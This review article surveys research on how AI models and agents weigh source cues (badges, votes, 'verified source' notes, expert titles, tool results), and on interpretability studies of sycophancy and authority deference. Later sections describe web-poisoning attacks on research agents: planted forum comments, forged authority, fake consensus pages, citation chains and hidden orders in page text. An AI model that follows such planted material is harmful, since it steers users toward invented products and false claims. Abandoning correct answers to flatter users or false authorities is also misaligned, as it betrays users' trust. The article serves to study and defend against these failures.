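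However, the researchers gave the models only the page's text, without the web address, date or headings. The study therefore tested whether a paragraph sounded credible, rather than whether the models recognised its publisher. The models, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are also long out of date. Even then, similarity between the question and the paragraph predicted the win rate well for every model except GPT-4, one of the strongest tested.

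Later experiments restored the missing information and found that it matters. The simplest explanation for the combined results is that a passage must first look relevant, and its source then affects how well it competes with other relevant passages. But a favoured source can sometimes make up for a worse match. Song and colleagues' agents often chose items from favoured sites even when those items met fewer of the user's requirements. *Whose Facts Win?* also found that repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse models' preferences.

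### Badges, ratings and votes

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model follows the accepted-answer mark when it is moved from one answer to another. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes thousands of Stack Overflow answers, but uses their acceptances and votes as outcomes to predict. The closest controlled evidence comes from shopping experiments.

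In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had agents choose one of eight products on a page. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so differences in the agents' choices show the effects of these features. One of the labels was "Overall Pick", a badge the shop itself awards.

In the researchers' statistical model, each feature multiplies the odds that the agent chooses a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge multiplied those odds by about 2.9. The table shows the resulting chance for a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen. The review figures are calculations from the published estimates.

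| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

An endorsement made the agents more likely to choose a product, while an advertising label made them slightly less likely to. The agents also responded to small differences in ratings, though not reliably. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

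All three models also favoured the top row of the page. When Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain-text list, the effects of position and the badge remained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item in the list, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The order of answers on a Q&A page may therefore influence agents as well as people.

Khan and colleagues got less consistent results with real offers from Amazon sellers, most of them little known. Without instructions about what to prioritise, Mistral-Nemo gave more weight to ratings and positive feedback, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more to price. The researchers didn't vary these features at random, so the study can't fully separate the reasons for the models' choices.

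The best evidence on votes comes from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarises Reddit discussions. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent it 10,000 questions, three times each, and compared the comments it used with others in the same threads. The typical selected comment had a higher vote score than about 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical unselected comment scored higher than 45%. Score was the strongest predictor of selection, even after the researchers accounted for the comment's place in the thread, length and age. An author's karma, Reddit's reputation points, had no significant overall association with selection. Burghardt and colleagues similarly found that reputation mattered little to human voters on Stack Exchange.

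But the tool may not be responding to the votes themselves. Helpful comments tend to earn votes, and the researchers had no direct measure of how well a comment answered the question. They also couldn't see whether the tool's search system ranks comments by score and passes only the top ones to the language model, in which case the preference for popular comments would come from the search system. The selected comments also tended to be more formal and directive than unselected comments with similar scores and positions.

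General-purpose models rarely cited Reddit. When Goyal and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to GPT-5 and required it to search the web, only seven of its 2,065 citations were to Reddit. It cited official and medical sites much more often. The questions were mostly about health, money, law, work and family life, so the result may not hold for programming. The search engine, rather than GPT-5, may also have done most of the filtering.

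Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, found that agents on a simulated social network were more likely to like or share posts that already had many likes and shares. These counts grew as the simulation ran, so the agents may have been responding to the posts' appeal rather than to the counts. The agents all used the same small Qwen model, and liking a post requires much less trust than installing a package.

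A plain-text badge had a large effect on shopping agents in these studies, so it is plausible that an agent would be more likely to follow a solution labelled "accepted answer". We can't estimate the size of that effect from these studies, because the two settings differ. A shop's badge appears to come from the platform rather than from one user, and the shopping agents couldn't try the products, whereas a coding agent can test a fix.

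### Where the preferences come from

Models may favour certain sources because they learn to associate those names with quality during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Khan and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by counting how often each news outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News often appeared with the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often but ranked high.

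The rankings could still come from pretraining. A count doesn't distinguish pages that praise an outlet's standards from pages that attack them, and the researchers tested only one phrase. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, which could explain why their rankings are so similar.

Training after pretraining also changes a model's preferences. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same Llama base, one that Meta had trained to follow instructions and one that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model. The two models' preferences differed markedly.

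Song and colleagues showed how such training can create a preference where there was none. They invented pairs of shops, so that models had no prior information about them, and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the user's request. The label of one shop, the target, was on the better product 80% of the time. When then tested on pairs of equally good products, the models chose the target shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about half before training. When the target's label had been on the better product only 20% of the time, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. When the label had been on the better product half the time, no preference appeared.

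The models learned to use a shop's name because it helped predict which product was better, even though training never rewarded the name directly. A person learns to trust a shop in much the same way, after several good purchases. In the real search results, too, sites whose items met users' requirements well tended to receive higher preference scores. This preference does little harm when two items are equally good, but it can mislead an agent when a good site carries a bad item. This is especially a problem for sites with user-generated content. A name like Stack Overflow reflects the record of millions of answers, so an agent can learn little from it about the person who wrote a particular answer.

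Human judgements may also shape these preferences, because developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people favour answers with citations, models might learn to treat citations as a sign of quality. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers had made between answers to scientific questions. When the analysis accounted for length and content, people slightly favoured answers that cited a wider variety of sources, but they also favoured answers with fewer citations overall. Every answer had at least one citation, so the data can't show whether people prefer cited answers to uncited ones.

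Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. These models favoured variety more strongly than people did, although they couldn't open the sources to check them. Developers who use model judges to prepare training data may therefore reward the appearance of broad support more than they would with human judges. But this evidence concerns the citations in a model's own answers, and a preference there may not affect how the model treats the pages it reads.

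A model that associates a site with certain qualities may use the site's name to fill in missing facts. Song and colleagues noticed that when a user asked for a low price and the listings showed no prices, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying that it was usually cheap. To test this, the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, and all five models they tested then chose the favoured shop less often, by between 3 and 28 percentage points. An agent that reads only search snippets has fewer facts than one that opens the pages, so it may rely more on the names of the sites.

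## Can an authoritative source overturn an answer the model had right?

In recent tests, most models often gave up a correct answer after reading one sentence about a "verified source". A famous name can also sway a model's choice between two similar products or articles, but there the model has little else to go on. Changing a correct answer should be harder, because the authority has to outweigh what the model already knows.

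### One question in three versions

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for one-sentence replies. Each question came in three versions: one without a note, one that began with a note that "the verified source" backed the right answer, and one in which the same note backed the wrong answer. For example, Qwen3.5 correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus when there was no note, but answered Saturn when the note named Saturn.

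To separate the effect of the note from ordinary mistakes, the researchers used only questions that a model got right without a note. They then counted how many of those answers changed when the note backed the wrong answer.

| Model | Wrong answers with no note | Right answers flipped by the wrong note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
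| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

The note turned 45% to 88% of right answers wrong in seven of the eight models, while Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. The researchers could score only 77% of Gemini's replies, but that share was the same with and without the note. They don't explain why Gemini's result differed. Gemini already got 97% of the scored questions right without the note, so the test can't show whether it would ignore a correct source.

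Some of the flipped answers may have been lucky guesses. With two options, a model that doesn't know the answer will still be right about half the time, so there should be roughly one lucky answer for every wrong one. On that assumption, about a third of Qwen3.5's right answers were guesses, and OLMo-3.1 did no better than chance. Guessing explains much less of the flipping in GPT-5.4, because only about 9% of its right answers would have been guesses. Even if the note flipped all of those, it would also have flipped about 40% of the answers GPT-5.4 knew.

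Switching can even be sensible if the model believes the note. When a model and a source disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. If they make mistakes independently, the better bet is whichever is right more often. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time, so it should usually switch if it believes that verified sources are right more often than that. But the note is weak evidence that the source is verified, because it names neither the source nor who checked it, and anyone can type the same words on a web page.

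Kumar and Chopra tested several wordings of the note on the five open-weight models. In every model, a hedged note that "one source suggests" the wrong answer flipped the fewest answers, and a note that cited a verified source flipped the most. The claim of verification had a much larger effect on Gemma-4 than confident wording alone. Gemma-4 answered wrongly about 13% of the time with the hedged note, 21% when the note called the answer "strongly suggested", and 66% or more when the note mentioned a verified source.

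### Experts, students, friends and other models

A person's rank has a similar effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A one-line hint attributed an answer to a person at one of four levels of expertise. In the medical tests, these ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. The hint gave no reasons, so only the person's stated expertise changed.

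A small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right without a hint. A wrong hint from the student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the same hint from the physician lowered it by 36. A correct hint from the physician raised it by 38 points. The physician's wrong hints also made the model more certain of its answers, so a user could not have relied on its confidence to spot the errors.

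Giving more weight to a physician than to a student is reasonable, especially for a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their method can't establish this because they read the probability of each option without letting the models write out their reasoning. One of the reasoning models scored only 26% on four-option medical questions without hints, about what guessing would give. Another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, did better with a student's wrong hint than with no hint (70% against 52%), which suggests that the prompt's format also affected accuracy.

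Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared how much human experts and other language models influence a model's answers. They told four models that a group of friends, experts or other models had all given the same answer to a yes/no question. That answer was wrong half the time. On reading comprehension, models gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when nine experts backed it and 16% when nine other models did. Without any advice they were wrong 10% to 12% of the time, so the experts had a much larger effect than the other models. The gap was similar on multi-step reasoning questions and moral judgements.

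Bajaj and Tiganj then had one human and one language model give opposite answers. When the human was an expert, the models that changed their minds moved toward the human 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. When the human was a friend, most changes went toward the other language model. The models were therefore responding to the word "expert" rather than favouring humans. Even with an expert involved, they changed their answers on only 7% to 13% of questions, partly because the expert often already agreed with them.

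### Finding the note's effect inside the model

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called activations. An activation direction is a pattern in those numbers that researchers can add or remove to test what it controls. Kumar and Chopra used one to test whether the same internal mechanism leads a model to defer to sources and agree with users.

They began by recording the activations at a chosen layer and position for many questions with the wrong note, and again for the same questions without it. Averaging over the questions cancels much of what is specific to each one. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the source direction *v*. The researchers then ran the model on questions with the wrong note and removed that direction from its activations *h*:

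*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), then *h* · *v* is 3. Setting α to 1 gives *h*′ = (0, 4), while setting it to 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The model still reads the note, so if it returns to the right answer, the removed direction probably helped the note change its answer.

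The researchers made a user direction in the same way, from prompts in which a user claiming to be a domain expert was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. They then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. The table shows how much this changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source backs the wrong answer | When the user backs it |
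|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5, removing each direction mainly affected the kind of deference used to find it. The effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users slightly more than removing the user direction did. But in all three models, removing the user direction reduced deference to sources by at most 11 points, so correcting sycophancy may still leave a model deferential to sources.

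Results from two closed models also support this conclusion. When a verified source backed the wrong answer, the share of wrong answers rose by 34.5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and 79.6 in Grok-4.20. When a user who claimed expertise backed it, the share fell by 3.1 points in GPT-5.4 and rose by 0.8 in Grok-4.20. A test of sycophancy alone would have made both models look almost unaffected by wrong suggestions.

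The removal results are surprising because the source and user directions are nearly the same. In GPT-OSS, their cosine similarity is 0.995, where 1 means identical directions. Removing the user direction therefore leaves only a tenth of the source direction's length (√(1 − 0.995²) ≈ 0.1), yet deference to the source fell by only 9 points. Perhaps both directions mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and the small part that differs represents who endorsed it. Kumar and Chopra find this plausible but didn't isolate the shared part.

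The researchers did test the difference between the directions more directly, using prompts that quoted an identical claim and differed only in whether the speaker was "a verified expert source" or "the user". They subtracted the average user activations from the average source activations, removed what the two had in common, and used the rest to shift the model's activations. Pushing a source prompt toward the user pattern reduced deference by 11 points in Qwen3.5, 31 in GPT-OSS and 19 in OLMo-3.1. This closed more than half of the gap in deference between source and user prompts without changing the text. Pushing a user prompt toward the source pattern raised deference by similar amounts. But only the source was described as a verified expert, so the pattern may represent expertise as much as the difference between a source and a user.

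### Where removal fails, and whether it could be a remedy

In OLMo-2, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the source from that of the assistant role in the layer they tested. As a control, they removed an "assistant direction", the difference between a model's activations in its usual role as an assistant and when it plays other characters. This had almost no effect in the three models above, but in OLMo-2 it reduced deference to sources by 70 points, compared with 66 for removing the source direction.

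Gemma-4 often followed the wrong note, but removing the direction barely changed its answers. The direction seems to represent the presence of a note without controlling whether the model follows it, since the directions from right notes and wrong notes were almost identical. A model can therefore defer strongly to sources without having a single direction that researchers can remove to stop the deference.

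To test whether removal could work as a remedy, Kumar and Chopra used a slightly different "authority direction", which averages the effects of right and wrong notes. Removing it reduced the share of questions on which Qwen3.5 followed the wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. The effect was smaller in OLMo-2 (82.8% to 53.3%), OLMo-3.1 (83.4% to 64.0%) and GPT-OSS (59.9% to 44.0%). These reductions include a few replies in which GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 still stated the wrong answer in a sentence and then added the right one after a marker, which the scoring software counted as correct.

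Removal didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the tests were so small that they could have missed losses of 6 to 14 points. More seriously, the researchers didn't check whether the models could still learn from correct sources. A coding agent that avoided false documentation by ignoring all documentation wouldn't be much use. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so people who use a closed model through its developer's service can't apply it themselves.

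### The case for a shared mechanism

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that sycophancy is mostly a side effect of a useful behavior, revising answers in response to new information. A user's opinion is one kind of information, and on this view a sycophantic model gives it too much weight, much as it might with any other weak evidence.

Shapira and colleagues added claims to multiple-choice questions and tested four recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Like Kumar and Chopra, they found that an apparently credible source changed answers far more often than a user did. When the user and a source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a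 better accuracy record. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which a tendency to please the user would not easily explain on its own.

Models that followed users more often also followed sources more often. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct and came on questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 resisted bad advice partly by rejecting good advice as well. When the researchers told models not to be sycophantic toward the user, without mentioning sources, the models followed sources less too.

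The researchers then examined the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of two older, smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the 1,000 weights whose removal should reduce sycophancy most while leaving ordinary question-answering intact. Setting those weights to zero reduced sycophancy on new questions but also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and deference to sources seem to depend on only some of the same weights.

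This is compatible with the idea that a shared signal registers an endorsement and a smaller one identifies who made it. The studies differ more in what they imply for training. Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that a fix for sycophancy could leave deference to sources largely intact, while Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that it would weaken that deference but also make models worse at learning from sources. Either could happen, depending on the fix. One study removed a direction at one layer and the other deleted a set of weights, and they used different models. A developer who trains a model to resist users would have to measure how it responds to both true and false claims from sources to know which had happened.

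### Early signal or late override?

Researchers also disagree about where in a model authority takes effect and whether one averaged direction can capture it. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models medical questions with hints from students and physicians. They used the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the physician's hint had no measurable effect until layer 28, where the probability of the right answer fell sharply and that of the hinted answer rose sharply. The same thing happened at layer 29 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers call these late layers, although layer 17 is just past the middle of Llama's 32.

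The logit lens can miss earlier steps, as Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They studied how a user's wrong opinion changes the answers of small models, including the same version of Llama. They copied activations, one layer at a time, from a run without the opinion into a run with it. This began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, although the logit lens showed no change until layer 17. Llama therefore seems to register the opinion before using it to select an answer.

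In Llama, a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried the user's opinion in the earlier layers. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. The same heads mattered whether the user named the answer or described it in other words, but the model's response to a question such as "Are you sure?" depended on a substantially different set. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) also reports that three kinds of sycophancy produced similar text but had distinct internal patterns. Nobody has yet shown whether models process a claim from a web source through the same internal pathway as a user's opinion.

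An early signal followed by a late choice would explain why both layers matter, but it doesn't settle whether the model still holds the right answer after the hint. Joswin and colleagues argue that the hint erases it. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the model's activations on prompts without a hint. On questions where the physician's hint flipped Gemma-2-9B's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Guessing would give 25%, so a score that low suggests that the classifiers were detecting the hinted answer. They may have learned to detect whichever answer the model was about to give, and if so, their low accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost the right one. In one example, Gemma-2-9B wrote out its reasoning, worked out the correct test results for a patient, and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted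 those results.

Joswin and colleagues also found that adding the effect of a physician's hint on a particular question reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, while adding the average effect over all questions did no better than a random control. They conclude that simple vector-based remedies won't work. But Kumar and Chopra, and Mammen and colleagues, both reduced deference by removing an averaged direction. Mammen and Joswin each worked on the other's study. Mammen and colleagues built their direction from the difference between expert-style and beginner-style answers, with no titles in the text, and found that it worked best in the middle layers.

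Differences in the experiments may explain the conflict. When a question has four options, a direction averaged over hints that point to different letters can't specify which wrong letter to choose. Kumar and Chopra's questions had only one wrong option, so pushing the model away from the right answer was enough. They also removed directions from prompts that contained the endorsement, whereas Joswin and colleagues only added them.

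This explanation is incomplete, because Joswin and colleagues also added the average difference between a physician's hint and a student's to prompts that already contained the student's hint, and therefore the letter, with almost no effect. They may have intervened too late, because they acted at the layer where the answer was already changing, while Kumar and Chopra removed Qwen3.5's source direction at layer 5 of 64. Removing an averaged direction at early, middle and late layers of the same model, using four-option questions, would test this.

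### Does a tool result carry extra authority?

An agent usually receives web content as a tool result, separate from the user's message. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tests whether a claim carries more weight when it arrives that way. In three studies with designs fixed in advance, Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code for an invented item or abstain. The model had no earlier knowledge to overturn, so the studies measured only whether it accepted a false code.

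In the first study, Opus 5 gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. When Bronder repeated the comparison four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0047), but the rate for the tool result was half that of the first study.

In the third study, the user told the model to inspect both a tool result and a text record. Opus 5 gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result, and in all 60 when it was in the text. The earlier gap therefore doesn't show that tool results have special authority. It may have appeared because the first two studies asked the model to retrieve a record, and only the tool result looked like one. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that a user's report of a lookup result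 changed most models' answers nearly as often as the result itself.

The first study also tested a tool result with extra fields marking the record as unchecked. Opus 5 still accepted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, and it gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. The numbers are small and the fields changed several things at once, but the warning seems to have made the model less useful without making it safer.

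### From short questions to working agents

Most of these experiments used short questions with a bare statement that somebody endorsed an answer, so the models had no page to read, author to look up or second source to consult. Kumar and Chopra also tested the false endorsement inside a block of text laid out like a retrieved document. Moving it there from its usual place reduced the share of wrong answers from 85% to 41% in Qwen3.5 and from 98% to 70% in GPT-OSS. Two OLMo models also followed it less often. Part of the effect in the main experiment therefore comes from where the endorsement appears, though it still influenced answers when placed in the document.

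Real cues are also less explicit than a claim of verification. An accepted-answer tick shows only that one person was satisfied. Since hedged notes flipped far fewer answers than verified ones, the 45% to 88% range is probably too high for an ordinary Q&A page. But an attacker who writes the page can claim that the advice is verified.

An agent that doesn't know the answer could be more vulnerable than these results suggest. The coding agent in the opening example searched because it couldn't explain the error, so it had no right answer for the page to overturn. Bronder's invented codes are closer to that situation than trivia is, and Opus 5 accepted nearly all the false codes once the user had told it to inspect the records.

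However, an agent can often check what it reads. In a separate run, Bronder gave Opus 5 a tool that returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false code, even in the 96 trials where the prompt contained one. But the tool was free and always right, and the prompt included an invitation to use it. An agent that finds a recommended package has no equivalent tool for determining with certainty whether the package is safe.

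None of these experiments measured what an agent does after its answer changes. Kumar and Chopra suggest an experiment that gives agents multi-step tasks and varies the source credited in a tool result and, separately, whether the claim is true. This would show whether a false endorsement changes an agent's actions as well as its answers, and whether an agent that resists false claims can still use true ones.

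## How do planted posts and pages become an agent's recommendation?

Planted text can influence a user only if the agent's search returns it and the agent then repeats its claim in the answer. The experiments with "verified source" notes skipped the search step, because the researchers put the note straight into the prompt. A real attacker has to get the text in front of the agent by commenting on a page that agents already read or by publishing new pages.

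### The same few forum threads

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that these searches often lead to the same pages, which makes the agent easier to target even though an outsider can't predict the searches. They ran 176 questions through three open-source research systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 groups, on subjects such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food near Austin.

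User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. An attacker would care more about how often a single page comes up. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. For each system, at least ten of the 11 groups had at least one user-generated page that came up for several questions. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these recurring pages, so a comment planted on one of them could reach both systems.

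The likely reason is that only a few popular threads discuss how to cancel a particular subscription, and a search engine ranks them highly for almost any wording. An agent that rephrases the question ten ways may get the same threads each time. However, the researchers built the groups by having a language model reword a smaller set of questions, so the questions in a group are probably more alike than real users' questions, which would exaggerate the overlap.

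For two commercial products, the researchers could see only which pages the reports cited. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research (three out of 748). An agent can use a page without citing it, so the true shares may be higher. The difference between the two products could come from the search results, the model's choice of sources or a rule about what it may cite.

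### Exposure times uptake

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack without posting anything online. For each group of questions, they chose the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often. They intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words to that page's snippet, promoting an invented product or business. If the agent's searches didn't return that page, the agent received none of the false text.

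The success rate is exposure multiplied by uptake. Exposure is the share of runs in which the planted text reached the agent, and uptake is the share of those runs in which the final report named the invented product. For Co-STORM, the success rate is about 31% (60.6% × 50.6%).

| System | Exposure | Uptake | Reports naming the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
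| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Uptake differs partly because the systems handle text differently. Co-STORM keeps every snippet it retrieves, while OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which removes some of the planted text. Reading more of the page didn't prevent uptake. When the researchers gave the systems full Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end, uptake was still 30% to 53%, even though the passage made up less than 4% of the retrieved text.

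Results varied widely by topic. An invented alternative to AAA, the American roadside-assistance club, appeared in 45% to 100% of the exposed reports, depending on the system. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%, perhaps because models are more likely to discount claims about unknown coins. Questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight rarely led to the same forum page twice, so the attack hardly ever reached the agent. These rates are rough because each group had only about 16 questions.

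After a draft of the study appeared, moderators of supplement forums reported that people were already using the forums to try to manipulate AI answers. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums. Exposure was 21.5% and uptake was 46.5%, so the system named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. Uptake was similar to the main experiment, but exposure was about two thirds lower, probably because the questions were more varied. For one planted comment, 10% may be more realistic than the main experiment's 31%.

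Even this assumes that the comment stays online long enough for a search engine to index it, and the researchers didn't test how often moderators would remove such comments. Some planted posts are hard to spot at first. The moderator of a biohacking forum showed 404 Media a thread in which someone asked for advice about cholesterol results. After others had replied, the poster edited the post to add a link to an app. The moderator, who believes the app's makers were behind the thread, deleted it.

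The results also come from a small, old model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which all three systems used. The researchers didn't attack the commercial products because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web.

### Does it matter that the comment is on Reddit?

Triedman told 404 Media that models rely on sites' moderators, which implies that being on Reddit gives a comment credibility. But Zhang said that models treat Reddit and government pages almost alike, which implies that being on Reddit hardly matters.

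The experiment can't show which explanation is right because all the planted text was on user-generated sites. A better test would put the same sentence on Reddit, a government site and an unknown blog, and make sure the agent saw it each time. If models trust a post because the site has moderators, the sentence should influence recommendations less on the blog than on Reddit. If they ignore the source, it should have the same influence on all three. The planted text was also written to suit the questions in its group, so the test would need a version that made the same claim in words less similar to the questions.

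Both explanations could be partly right if Reddit's advantage comes from search rankings. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found that user-generated pages ranked first in 52% of 225 product searches, most of them in Chinese, and filled 19% of positions four to ten. An attacker who comments on one of those pages benefits from its ranking even if the model treats the site like any other.

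### Forged authority and synthetic consensus

An attacker who publishes new pages doesn't have to get past a forum's moderators, but must invent a reputation because the pages have none. In March 2026, a televised consumer-protection investigation in China made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

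Chen and colleagues compared different ways of inventing a reputation in a test called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and paired each with a product or service for the attacker to promote. They ran every question seven times on each of 13 models, once with clean search results and once with each of six attacks, for a total of 308 cases per model. In every attack, the agent's first search returned the planted material, so the results don't measure how hard it would be to get a page ranked.

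Three of the attacks relied on differences between what a person sees and what a program reads. One hid an order to the agent in parts of the page that people don't normally see, and another hid a false claim in the same places. The third put a false claim in the search snippet but not on the page.

The other three attacks faked credibility. Forged authority used one page, synthetic consensus used three pages that seemed to agree independently, and the citation chain used a review that cited a fake authority and a forum post that cited both. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded on seven of the models, along with the average for all 13.

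| Model | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
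| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The overall rates look low because the hidden-text and snippet attacks succeeded only 0.3% to 2.4% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception. It accepted a hidden false fact in 18.2% of cases but followed an order hidden in the same places in only 2.3%, which supports the distinction between false advice and orders.

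Agreement's higher average success than authority's may partly reflect the number of pages used. Forged authority used one page, while the other two attacks used three, which also pushed more real results out of the list. Success also varied by subject, with synthetic consensus succeeding in 42% of cases about law but only 8% of those about health.

The two most resistant models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noticed that the planted pages might be coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, and the researchers suggest that it relied more on prior knowledge. That would help explain why it nearly always accepted the invented add-on skills in the side test, since it could have had little prior knowledge of them.

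In 15% of the cases where the citation chain failed, the model's answer was still substantially closer to the attacker's claim than its answer to the same question with clean results. Success also depended on the agent framework. Moving Gemini 3 Flash to OpenClaw, an open-source framework, raised the success rate of forged authority by 32 percentage points, but the same move made two other models more resistant to it.

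GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers. This could have biased the results, but the researchers found little sign of it. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with GPT-5.4-mini's judgements on a sample of answers. When Claude rewrote a sample of the planted pages, the result for GPT-5.4-mini changed in at most one case.

The snippet results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, in which 13 words in a snippet were enough about half the time on two of the systems. Reddit's name might have helped, as might the older model or the format, since a long report that lists many options has room for one more. It is also easier to get an agent to name a product than to recommend it. The snippet in SearchGEO also made a claim that didn't appear on the page itself.

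### Three pages by one author

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate of synthetic consensus rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The citation chain also worked better with more pages. Multiple copies of the same forged-authority page did no better than one, so the model wasn't just responding to the number of results. Moving the three pages from the top of the list to the middle or bottom had no clear effect.

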